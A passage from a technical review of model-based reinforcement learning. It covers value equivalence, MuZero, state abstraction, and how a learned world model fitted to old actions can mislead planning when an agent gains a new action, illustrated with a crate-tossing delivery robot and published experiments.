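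Leaving even one policy out of the test can remove the guarantee of optimal planning. If the omitted policy is the only optimal one, the model may assign it too low a value, and planning would then select a different policy. Grimm and colleagues conclude that, without further information about the environment or the agent, the class of models that covers all deterministic policies is the largest one that guarantees optimal planning.

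The guarantee also assumes that the agent cares only about its average return. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives a counterexample with one state and two actions, in which every policy has an average return of zero. Always choosing action $b$ gives a total return equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, but in the model it gives exactly 0. The model matches every policy's value, but an agent that dislikes variance should always choose the other action, and it would have no reason to if it planned with the model.

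Kastner and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. If an agent's goal is anything other than an increasing function of the expected return, some environment has a proper value-equivalent model that can lead the agent to a worse policy. A model that matched the whole distribution of returns for every policy would solve the problem for any attitude to risk, but learning such a model is intractable in general. A designer who makes an agent more cautious may therefore need a new model even if the agent gains no new actions.

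### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero is the best-known system whose training resembles value equivalence. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected functions, which they trained together:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as images of a Go board, into an internal state.
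- The dynamics function takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and estimates its value and the probability of each move.

MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of actions in its model. It ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. The search produces better move probabilities and a better estimate of the current value than the prediction function alone.

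MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. It encodes the first position of each stretch as an internal state, then feeds the dynamics function the next five actions it actually took. At each step, it compares its predicted reward, move probabilities and value with targets. The reward target is the reward it received, and the target for the move probabilities comes from the search it ran at that point in the game. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards and the search's estimate of the value after them.

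None of the targets is an image or a board position. The internal state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, and it doesn't have to match the environment's true state. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this to reduce how much information the model has to keep.

At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model was as effective as searching with the real rules, even when searches lasted up to ten seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. This is evidence that the model supports good planning in the games it was trained on, but direct measurements of its errors on unfamiliar policies are less favourable.

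Grimm and colleagues' 2021 paper connects this procedure to proper value equivalence. They analyse a simplified loss that leaves out the move probabilities and uses squared errors:

$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \left(V_{t+k} - v(z^k)\right)^2 + \left(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z^k)\right)^2 \right]$$

Here $z^k$ is the internal state after $k$ imagined steps, $v(z^k)$ and $\tilde r(z^k)$ are the value and reward predicted from it, $r_{t+k}$ is the real reward, and $V_{t+k}$ is the value target. For the policy $\pi$ that collected the data, they show that for some constant $C$

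$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_t)\right] \ge \left\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \right\rVert^2,$$

where both sides average over the states that $\pi$ visits. The right side is the error in a test of proper value equivalence for $\pi$, with $K$ updates in the model. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore lowers a ceiling on this error.

In the proof, Grimm and colleagues first show that the loss on individual samples is at least as large as a loss on expected values, because the average of a squared error is at least as large as the square of the average error. They then drop every value term except those for zero steps and $K$ steps. The zero-step term limits how far $v$ can be from the true value of $\pi$, and the $K$-step term, together with the reward terms, limits the model's error when it updates $v$.

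This argument makes the simplifying assumptions that the search's value estimates equal the learned value function, and that the value function's largest error is at most a constant multiple of its average error over the visited states. The bound is also one-sided. In a random environment, the loss can't reach zero even with a perfect model, because individual outcomes differ from their averages.

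More importantly, the result covers only one policy, while the planning guarantee requires all deterministic policies. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues had instead suggested that MuZero's training covers many policies, because it uses many different action sequences, and many functions, because it predicts move probabilities as well as values. They offered this as a possible explanation for its strong results. In both descriptions, the action sequences come from the agent's own play, so the model gets no training on actions the agent never takes.

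In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues also tested whether covering more policies helps. They stored past versions of MuZero's policy and value function, and trained the model to predict the values of those old policies too. Because the recorded rewards came from the current policy, they corrected the targets for the difference in behaviour. Across the 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, the change improved final scores by a small but statistically significant amount ($p = 0.044$). The effect varied widely between games. The average score on Road Runner rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, while on Wizard of Wor it fell from about 79,000 to 54,000. All the stored policies chose from the same actions as the current one.

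### Merging the two kinds of crate

Suppose the delivery robot that can only push has a model that merges empty crates and crates of glass into one state, "crate", and predicts that a push earns 10 and ends the episode. In the true environment, the Bellman update for pushing is $10 + \gamma v(\text{end})$ for both kinds of crate. The merged model gives the same update for every function $v$, so it passes even the strictest version of the 2020 test.

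A longer shift makes the test harder. Suppose a new crate arrives after each delivery, half of the crates hold glass, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Every push still earns 10, so a crate of either kind is worth $10 / (1 - 0.9) = 100$. The merged model doesn't predict the contents of the next crate, so comparing it with the environment requires filling in this detail. Following a construction from Grimm and colleagues' 2021 paper, suppose the model treats every new crate as empty. Updating the true values once in this model gives $10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100$ for both kinds of crate. The values don't change, so the model is properly value equivalent for pushing.

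The merged model fails the 2020 test, however, if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function. One such function is 1 for an empty crate and 0 for a crate of glass. Its correct update is $10 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 10.45$, but the model gives $10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$. The pushing robot does not need this function to plan. If its planner starts with a guess of zero everywhere, its next guesses are 10, 19 and 27.1, always the same for both kinds of crate. Updating any function with this property for pushing gives another function with the same property, and the merged model is right for all of them.

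The result depends on the robot ignoring the contents when it acts. It has to ignore them when pushing is its only action, but not if it could also wait beside a crate and earn nothing. A policy of pushing empty crates and waiting forever at the first crate of glass would then be worth about 18 from an empty crate. In the merged model, where glass never arrives, the same policy would be worth 100. The model would therefore fail the test for all deterministic policies, but it would still lead to the right plan, since always pushing is best in both the model and reality. Matching every deterministic policy is enough to guarantee a good plan, but it isn't always necessary.

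## What a new action does to a model fitted to the old ones

While the delivery robot could only push, a model that treated empty crates and crates of glass as the same was as useful as a perfect one. Once the robot can toss, the model can give its planner only one prediction for tossing either kind, and no single prediction is right for both. Tossing earns 12 if the crate is empty and −20 if it holds glass, so any number the model stores will be off by at least 16 for one kind of crate.

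The general argument has three premises:

1. The agent fitted its model only to Bellman updates under its old actions.
2. The model may therefore lack distinctions between states that made no difference to those updates.
3. The effects of the new action depend on at least one of the missing distinctions.

If all of this is true, adding an entry for the new action can't repair the model, and the agent has to change how the model describes states. Some new actions may not cause this failure, because training may have kept the distinction anyway or predicting the new action's effects may not require it.

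A model that merges states has to store one reward for each action in each group of states. When the agent fits that reward to data, it gets an average:

$$\bar r(g, a) = \sum_{s \in g} w_a(s)\, r(s, a)$$

Here $g$ is a group of states, and $w_a(s)$ is the share of the group's data on action $a$ that comes from state $s$. Pushing earns the same reward in every state of the group, so the weights don't affect its entry. The entry for tossing depends heavily on the weights, because it describes tossing for the mix of crates on which the robot tried it. If that mix changes, the entry becomes wrong even though tossing works exactly as before.

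### How skills determine what a model must represent

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, come closest to this argument. They asked which facts a robot must represent in order to plan with a given set of skills. Each skill $o$ is an option with a set $I_o$ of states in which it can start. If the robot begins somewhere in a set of states $Z$, it can be certain of carrying out skill $o_1$ and then skill $o_2$ only if

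$$Z \subseteq I_{o_1} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Im}(Z, o_1) \subseteq I_{o_2},$$

where $\mathrm{Im}(Z, o_1)$ is the set of states that $o_1$ might lead to from $Z$. Longer plans need one more test of this kind for each step. Konidaris and colleagues prove that a model must be able to represent these starting sets and outcomes to judge every plan correctly, and that it needs nothing else. A new skill brings its own starting set, and the model has to compare the outcomes of the old skills with it.

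For example, a robot's grasp may end in either of two configurations, only one of which allows the next skill to start. Before the robot has that skill, its model can represent both configurations as "holding the object". Once the robot gains the skill, the same model will predict success for plans that fail because the grasp ended in the wrong configuration.

Changing an agent's skills can change the whole set of symbols it needs. In another example from the paper, a robot that drives to the middle of a wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", while a robot in the same room that follows the walls until it reaches a corner or a door needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner".

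A new skill can also make a model wrong about an old skill. Konidaris and colleagues built a robot that learned its own symbols for moving a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. Its model had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because the bottle could only be in the cooler, the cupboard or the robot's gripper, and the robot could place it in the cupboard by ruling out the other two. Suppose the robot then learned to put the bottle on the floor. Its rule for picking up the bottle at the cupboard checks only that the gripper is empty and that the bottle isn't in the cooler. With the bottle on the floor, both checks would succeed and the robot would reach into an empty cupboard.

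The proof requires a model that can judge every possible plan. An agent that only has to find one good plan may need fewer distinctions. Speed is also a strong practical reason to leave out whatever the current skills don't require. With its small set of symbols, the bottle robot found its plans in about five milliseconds.

### The cost of merging the crates

Suppose that 95% of crates are empty when the robot learns to toss. It tosses many crates and adds the average result to its merged model:

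$$0.95 \times 12 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 10.4$$

A push earns 10, which is less than a toss earns on average, so the robot now tosses every crate. This is the right decision for a robot that can't tell the crates apart. If it could, it would earn an average of 11.9 by pushing the glass and tossing the rest.

The warehouse then changes suppliers, and half of the new crates hold glass. The model still predicts 10.4 for a toss, but the real average is −4.

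| Share of empty crates | Toss empty crates, push glass | Always push | Always toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.9 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 11 | 10 | −4 |

With half the crates full of glass, the robot loses 15 per crate compared with the best policy. If it never tossed, it would lose only 1. A smaller change in the mix would also make tossing a mistake, since always tossing is worse than always pushing when fewer than 93.75% of crates are empty.

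Refusing a new action can lose more reward than it does in this example. If tossing an empty crate earned 100, refusing to toss would lose 45 per crate at the new supplier's mix, while tossing everything would still lose 15. The example also assumes that the reward of −20 captures all the harm of breaking glass. Whether it does is a question about the robot's values rather than its predictions.

### Why a new action splits groups of states

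The usual test for merging states without losing anything relevant is bisimulation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, gives the condition. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ in $A$ and every group $g$,

$$r(s_1, a) = r(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in g} p(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in g} p(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

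For two states to be grouped together, each action must earn the same reward in both and have the same chance of leading to each group. Empty crates and crates of glass meet this condition for a robot that can only push, but not for one that can also toss.

Enlarging the action set can split these groups but never merge them. The larger set $A^+$ keeps all the old conditions and adds new ones, so any grouping that passes the test for $A^+$ also passes it for $A$. Every grouping that passes for $A$ is the coarsest one or a subdivision of it, so the coarsest grouping for $A^+$ must be the old coarsest grouping or a subdivision of it. This parallels the result that adding policies can only shrink the class of value-equivalent models.

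The old groups are therefore a good place to start a revision. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) presents an algorithm that takes any grouping of states and finds the coarsest subdivision that passes such a test. A designer who knew exactly what the new action does could run the algorithm on the old groups instead of starting from the individual states.

A split can spread to states that the new action doesn't directly affect. Suppose again that a new crate arrives after each delivery. The merged model needs to predict only that a push earns 10 and leads to another crate. Once the model separates empty crates from those holding glass, it must also predict how likely the next crate is to be empty after a push. If crates from one conveyor belt are usually empty and crates from another usually hold glass, the model must now record the belt too, even though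 the belt makes no difference to pushing or tossing the current crate.

Losing an action has the opposite effect because it removes conditions. A robot that can no longer toss can keep its detailed model, which is still correct but makes more distinctions than the robot needs.

The proof assumes that the old actions keep their effects and that the test compares the same action in both states. Some methods allow actions to be relabelled, so that "left" in one state can correspond to "right" in its mirror image. Under these methods, a new action can make two states equivalent that were not equivalent before. For example, suppose action $a$ earns 10 and action $b$ earns nothing in one state, while both earn 10 in another. No relabelling makes these states match. If a new action earns 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, each state has two actions that earn 10 and one that earns nothing,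 so relabelling can match them.

The result also requires exact agreement. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013) groups states that behave approximately the same under all policies or only some of them. When some error is tolerated, there may be several equally coarse groupings, and a designer who recomputes the groups after the agent gains an action may get a rearrangement of the old groups instead of a subdivision. A grouping built for only some policies can also fail when the agent adopts a policy outside that set, even if it has gained no new actions.

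### Abstractions that keep only the best values

Many state abstractions are coarser than bisimulation because they preserve only what matters for the best policy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes five types of abstraction, using a classification the same researchers published in 2006. The paper doesn't discuss new actions, but the last column of the table follows from its definitions.

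| Abstraction | What states in the same group must share | Possible effect of a new action |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{\text{model}}$ | Rewards and transitions between groups, as in bisimulation | Splits only |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | The value of each action under every policy | Splits only |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Splits and mergers |
| $\phi_{a^*}$ | The best action and its value | Splits and mergers |
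| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | The best action | Splits and mergers |

Groups can merge under the last three types because a new action can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot can push or pull crates at two docks, each reached by its own lift. Pushing earns 10 at the north dock and 8 at the south dock, while pulling earns 8 at the north dock and 9 at the south dock. If the robot learns to toss crates for 12 at either dock, tossing becomes the best action at both, so $\phi_{a^*}$ and $\phi_{\pi^*}$ can merge the docks. $\phi_{Q^*}$ must keep the docks separate because pushing still earns different amounts at each. It can merge the lifts, however, because each now leads to a dock where the robot can earn 12.

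These abstractions can save a lot of space, but they leave out facts that a new action might need. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid world with four features: two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour number, but the penalty is 1 plus the current colour number, so this is never worth doing. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1 and has no other effect. $\phi_{Q^*}$ keeps the coordinates and the colour, $\phi_{a^*}$ keeps only the coordinates, and $\phi_{\pi^*}$ keeps only X.

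The model that keeps only X is too coarse even for the existing actions, because standard planning methods find a suboptimal policy with it. Walsh and colleagues prove that the other four types always preserve an optimal policy, but only for the actions the agent already has. Suppose the agent gains an action that opens a shortcut whenever the colour number is zero. $\phi_{a^*}$ has dropped the colour, while $\phi_{Q^*}$ has kept it because it affects the cost of an action the agent never takes. If the shortcut depended on the counter instead, even bisimulation would be inadequate, because it drops the counter.

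Learning from many tasks may not protect an agent that gains a new action. Walsh and colleagues' method for transferring abstractions keeps any feature that matters in at least one task it has seen. This makes the model less specialized, but they warn that the chosen features may be insufficient for a rare task or after training on only a few tasks. A feature that matters only for a new action will not have mattered in any of the old tasks, so the method would not keep it.

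### Counting the unknown predictions

Suppose an agent has learned the full transition model of an environment with three states and two actions. For each state and action, two of the three transition probabilities are free, so the model has $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ free parameters.

A third action adds two parameters in each of the three states, or six in total. (The bound Grimm and colleagues published for value-equivalent models allows nine, because it doesn't use the fact that probabilities sum to one.) The old data can't be used to estimate these six parameters unless the agent assumes that the new action is related to the old ones.

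The number of free parameters grows much more if the model also has to split a state. With four states and three actions, the model has $4 \times 3 \times 3 = 36$ free parameters, 24 more than before. Half of those 24 describe the new action, and the other half describe the old actions in greater detail. The agent may be able to learn the half for the old actions from its old data, but only if it recorded which of the two finer states it was in.

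### Whether the model is wrong or merely silent

One objection is that a model fitted to pushing doesn't cover tossing, so it is incomplete rather than wrong after the robot learns to toss. On this view, the robot only needs to add predictions about tossing to the model.

If a robot's model stores its predictions in a table, the table has no entry for a new action such as tossing. The planner therefore can't choose to toss, and the robot goes on pushing. The model's predictions about pushing are as accurate as before, so the only loss is the benefit of the new action.

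A neural network is different because it usually takes the action as an input and makes a prediction for any input of the right form, even if it wasn't trained on that action. Some methods deliberately use old actions to predict the effects of new ones. If the robot assumes, as Chandak and colleagues do, that similar actions have similar effects, and treats tossing as similar to pushing, it may predict about 10 for a toss whatever is in the crate.

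The objection is also weaker when a new action splits groups of states. In the long shift, "pushing leads to another crate" is still true, but the planner can no longer value a push from that alone. The model must now predict which kind of crate comes next, so it is missing information about pushing as well as about the new action.

### Whether networks keep the missing detail

A model may lack a distinction, but value equivalence doesn't require it to discard anything. A large neural network may well retain information about a crate's contents because they were visible in the camera image. MuZero's training targets, for example, don't prevent its internal state from containing extra detail.

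If the network has kept information about the contents, the robot may need only a new output for tossing. The network already makes the right distinction and only has to use it differently.

But the old training doesn't ensure that a network retains information about the crate's contents. Two networks can predict pushing equally well even if only one retains this information, so whether a network does so depends on its architecture, initial parameters and spare capacity. A network may also encode the contents from a camera image but lose that information as it predicts further steps, because none of its training targets required it to keep it. A planner using such a network to evaluate pushing a crate across the warehouse and then tossing it would be unable to predict whether the toss will break anything. Experiments are needed to determine how much detail real networks keep.

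### Whether refitting repairs the model

The most practical objection is that learning agents constantly collect new data and refit their models. After a few broken crates, the robot should correct its mistake.

Refitting limits the losses even if the robot continues to merge the crates. Suppose it has tossed 1,000 crates with an average reward of 10.4 when the share of glass rises to half. After about 29 more tosses, on average, the overall average will fall below 10 and the robot will stop tossing. By then it will have lost about 435 compared with the best policy. A robot that gives more weight to recent data would stop sooner.

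Refitting can't recover the remaining loss of 1 per crate, because the best policy requires the robot to tell the crates apart. Refitting can also leave the robot stuck once it returns to pushing, because pushing earns the same rewards whatever the crates contain. If the old supplier comes back, the robot will have no reason to start tossing again unless it occasionally experiments.

To do better, the robot must refit its model with a finer description of states. This is much easier if it has kept its camera images, since it can look for differences between the crates that broke and those that didn't. If it has stored only the word "crate", it cannot recover what the old crates contained. The usual guarantees for learned models also do not directly extend to data that an agent collects through merged states, as *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*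 (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2023) points out. One difficulty is that the samples may not be independent, because the detailed state behind a merged one can depend on what the agent did earlier.

A finer description also needs more data. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proposes a statistical test for choosing between finer abstractions, which leave out less of the environment, and coarser ones, which allow more reliable estimates from a limited sample. If 5% of crates hold glass, there is a 36% chance that the robot's first 20 tosses will include no glass. The robot would then have 20 recorded rewards of 12 and no evidence that it should divide the crates into two groups.

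Some methods for learning new actions rely on assumptions that rule out this difficulty. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, study agents that gain and lose actions over a sequence of tasks, such as a robot whose two-fingered hand receives two more fingers. They assume that all tasks share the same state space and that an action has the same effects and rewards whenever it is available.

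Their method represents each action by the change of state it causes. An encoder turns a pair of successive states into a point in a space of action representations, and a decoder turns a point in that space into probabilities over the available actions. The policy chooses points in this space, so it doesn't depend directly on the list of actions. When the agent gains actions, the method adds outputs to the decoder, lets the agent explore, and retrains the encoder and decoder. It limits how far the decoder can change, to avoid forgetting. It lets the encoder change freely because Pan and colleagues found this crucial for learning a good representation.

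This finding gives some support to the claim that adding an entry isn't enough, since a part of the network not specific to any action also had to change. But the evidence is indirect, because the encoder represents actions rather than states, and the assumption of a shared state space excludes cases where the agent's description of the world lacks something the new action depends on.

### Which gains cause the problem

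The argument applies most directly to a new basic action, such as tossing. The agent has no data on it, and predicting the effects of the old actions may never have required the distinctions that the new action's effects depend on.

A fully correct one-step model can already predict the effects of a new skill made of old actions, but a problem can still arise if the planner treats the skill as a single action. Suppose the robot could already push or wait, and an engineer adds a skill that pushes empty crates and waits beside glass. Pushing has the same effect on both kinds of crate, and so does waiting, but the skill earns 10 with empty crates and nothing with glass. In a merged model, the skill's entry would again be an average.

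In this case the average does little harm. A skill's value can't exceed that of the best policy over the actions it consists of. If the states passed the bisimulation test, that best value is the same in every state of the group, so the skill's averaged value can't exceed it either. The greater danger is that the skill takes the agent to states where its model was never accurate, like the loading dock at the top of the ramp.

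A new tool or effector can cause more problems than either of these, because it can also change the effects of old actions and add features to the state. Where the old actions change, the model makes wrong predictions rather than none. The rule that groups of states can only split no longer applies, because a change in the old actions can remove differences between states as well as create them. For example, suppose a robot used to push light crates faster than heavy ones. If a heavy new arm slows the robot to the same speed with both, its model may no longer need to include their weight.

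Many new actions are harmless. Suppose tossing worked for small crates but not large ones. If the robot already recorded size because it had trouble pushing large crates, it could add an entry for tossing without changing its description of states. The merged model also wouldn't lead to a bad decision if every crate in the warehouse were empty, or if a toss never earned more than 9, since the average would then be below the 10 the robot earns by pushing.

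The merged model can be wrong about the new action and still lead the robot to choose correctly. If tossing a crate of glass earned 11 instead of −20, tossing would be the best action for both kinds of crate. The model would predict a reward between 11 and 12, which is wrong for every crate, but the robot would lose no reward by relying on it.

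## Tests of learned models on unfamiliar actions

Researchers have tested how well learned models predict the results of actions that an agent rarely takes. These tests use only actions the agent already has, so they bear only indirectly on the argument about new actions. If a model makes large errors on unusual sequences of old actions, we have little reason to trust its predictions about a new one. But a model that passes may still leave out information that only a new action requires, such as the contents of the delivery robot's crates.

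The tests are most relevant to new skills made of old actions.

### MuZero's errors on unlikely action sequences

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's model at several points in training. To measure a model's error, they chose a state and a sequence of $h$ actions, and compared the discounted reward that the sequence really earns with the reward that the model predicts:

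$$\left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \tilde r_{t+k} \right|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $\tilde r$ the predicted one. All three tasks were deterministic, so each sequence had only one real result.

The errors for the agent's own behaviour were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the lengths used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

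He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

Errors on action sequences that no sensible agent would take might not matter, so the researchers also used models from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so a search that uses an early model may overlook those policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because its five-step test was too short for the policies to earn different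 rewards.

The later policies used the same actions as the earlier ones, so an agent's model can become inadequate just because the agent gets better at what it already does.

### How the policy prior hides the errors

MuZero can still play well with such a model because its search favours familiar actions. The move probabilities from its prediction function, known as the policy prior, guide the search. In an internal state $z$, the search next tries the action that maximizes

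$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the current estimate of the action's value, $N(z,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $\pi_\theta(a \mid z)$ is its prior probability, and $c$ is a number slightly above 1.25. After 100 simulations, the second term is about 6.3 for an untried action with a prior of 0.5, but only 0.013 for one with a prior of 0.001. The search will rarely try the second action unless its estimated value is unusually high.

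Training pushes the prior towards the agent's own behaviour, so the prior mostly favours actions that the model predicts well. The agent's scores are therefore a poor measure of the model's errors on other actions.

To expose those errors, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the learned value function with random play inside the model, so that good value estimates couldn't compensate for bad predictions. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search using the real environment's rules. When they restored the learned prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with the real rules. In Breakout, planning did not improve on the prior.

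A prior also helps a search with perfect rules, because it points to good actions, but in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it helped more with the learned model. In a check on Cart Pole, the model made smaller errors on the sequences the search tried with the prior than on those it tried without it. The length of the search may account for some of the failure, since the search looked up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander and the model had trained on only 10.

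The prior would not solve the problem of a new action. If an engineer adds tossing to a MuZero-style delivery robot, there is no past behaviour from which to set the prior probability of a toss. The search will hardly consider tossing if that probability is low, and will rely on predictions that no data supports if it is high.

He and colleagues caution that their conclusions don't directly extend to methods that add other training losses to MuZero's.

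### Taxi routes with forced detours

Models that predict sequences rather than rewards can have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and the models learned to predict the next direction. One set of training routes contained shortest paths, another shortest paths under randomly varied traffic, and a third random walks.

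The models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
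|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A single detour was probably enough to make most of the shortest-path model's routes invalid. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. At that rate, about 32% of routes with 38 turns, the approximate average in the model's training data, would have at least one detour.

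MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy falls to 67% if 1% of streets are closed. The published experiment forced the model to make turns that took it somewhere it wouldn't have gone, but closed no streets. The difference matters because closing a street would change the environment.

The model trained on random walks was much more robust, although its share of valid routes fell to 51% when 75% of turns were replaced with the legal turn it ranked lowest. It also had the most training data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path model. But the varied-traffic model was no more robust than the shortest-path model, even though it had 31 million training routes and a network the same size as the random-walk model's. Variety in the training routes therefore seems to matter more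 than their number.

Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same pattern. A model trained on championship games completed every test game legally when none of its moves were replaced. It completed only 66% of games legally when 1% of its moves were replaced at random, and 5% when 10% were replaced. A model trained on synthetic games completed at least 97% legally, even with half its moves replaced.

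### Whether the taxi models had a map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model had merged states that it should keep apart, which its failures on detours don't show. Each state consisted of a current intersection and a destination. For pairs of different states, they looked for sequences of turns that were legal from one state but not the other, and checked whether the model made the same distinction. The shortest-path model recovered only 20% of these differences, while the random-walk model recovered nearly all of them.

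This test is much more demanding than checking whether the next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that ignores the board and chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

The random-walk model did badly on a different test. When two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, it allowed the same continuations only half the time. A map reconstructed from its routes also included streets with impossible directions. Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the taxi models had recovered the true street map.

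In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this for the random-walk model. They could identify the taxi's current position from the model's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that state to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

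According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model represents the street map accurately but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. Repeated detours lead to states that are rare in the training data, in which the taxi has already made many moves but is still far from its destination. In these states, the model's internal signal for the taxi's position weakens, and signals for other intersections can interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

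In the other two models, they could identify only 13% of intersections as reliably (shortest-path model) and 17% (varied-traffic model), which agrees with the findings of Vafa and colleagues. Training on a narrow range of behaviour can therefore leave a model without a good map, even if it gives excellent directions.

Both studies examined worlds with a finite number of states and deterministic moves, and Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

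### Grouping states by their legal moves

A model's errors may also depend on which actions it had to predict. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by giving trained models small sets of examples from new tasks and examining how they generalized. A model that has learned the rules of Othello, for example, should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards.

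All five types of neural network tested predicted legal Othello moves about 90% of the time or better, but did poorly on the new tasks. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

This is more relevant to the central argument than the detour tests are, because the networks grouped states partly by the actions available in them. If the game gained a new kind of move that was legal on only one of two boards the networks had grouped together, the grouping would cause errors.

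However, a network that tends to group states may still preserve the differences between them. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly but keeps them distinguishable. They argue that the similarity makes the model more robust, since a model that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn. That protection may also fail if the set of turns changes.

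The 2025 study includes a more striking failure outside games. A transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet and fitted formulas to its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when a model was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. The experiment tested a new prediction task rather than new actions, but it shows that a model can predict almost perfectly and still fail when used for something new.

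### Models that ignore preconditions

In many tasks, an action works only after the agent has done something else. In the game Craftax, for example, an agent can mine stone only after making a wooden pickaxe. *AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary world models learn an action's usual result but not the conditions it requires. A model trained mostly on successful mining may predict that mining will succeed without a pickaxe.

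Let $F(s) \subseteq A$ be the set of actions whose preconditions hold in state $s$. Zhang and colleagues focus on steps that change this set, so that $F(s_{t+1}) \ne F(s_t)$. They add a graph of prerequisites to an ordinary world model to track what the agent has achieved and what it can do next.

In four simple grid games that Zhang and colleagues designed, the graph reduced the average prediction error by a factor of 1.7 to about 100. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the ordinary model's error grew 74-fold between the first and eighth predicted steps, compared with 5.5-fold for the model with the graph. However, the error reported for the ordinary model's eighth step in MiniHack is too large to be consistent with the model's reported average over all eight steps.

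The graph did not reduce prediction error in the more complex games. With the graph, the error was slightly higher in Crafter and about 22 times higher in Craftax, though both models' errors in Craftax were tiny. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the games showing a newly available action only through small or symbolic changes. In KeyDungeon, a fifth grid game, the graph halved the error in the main comparison but made no difference in a separate test with the full training set.

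In Craftax, the model with the graph recognized changes in the set of available actions with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary model. The comparison was uneven because the model with the graph had been trained to recognize these changes, while the researchers had to infer the ordinary model's answers from its internal state.

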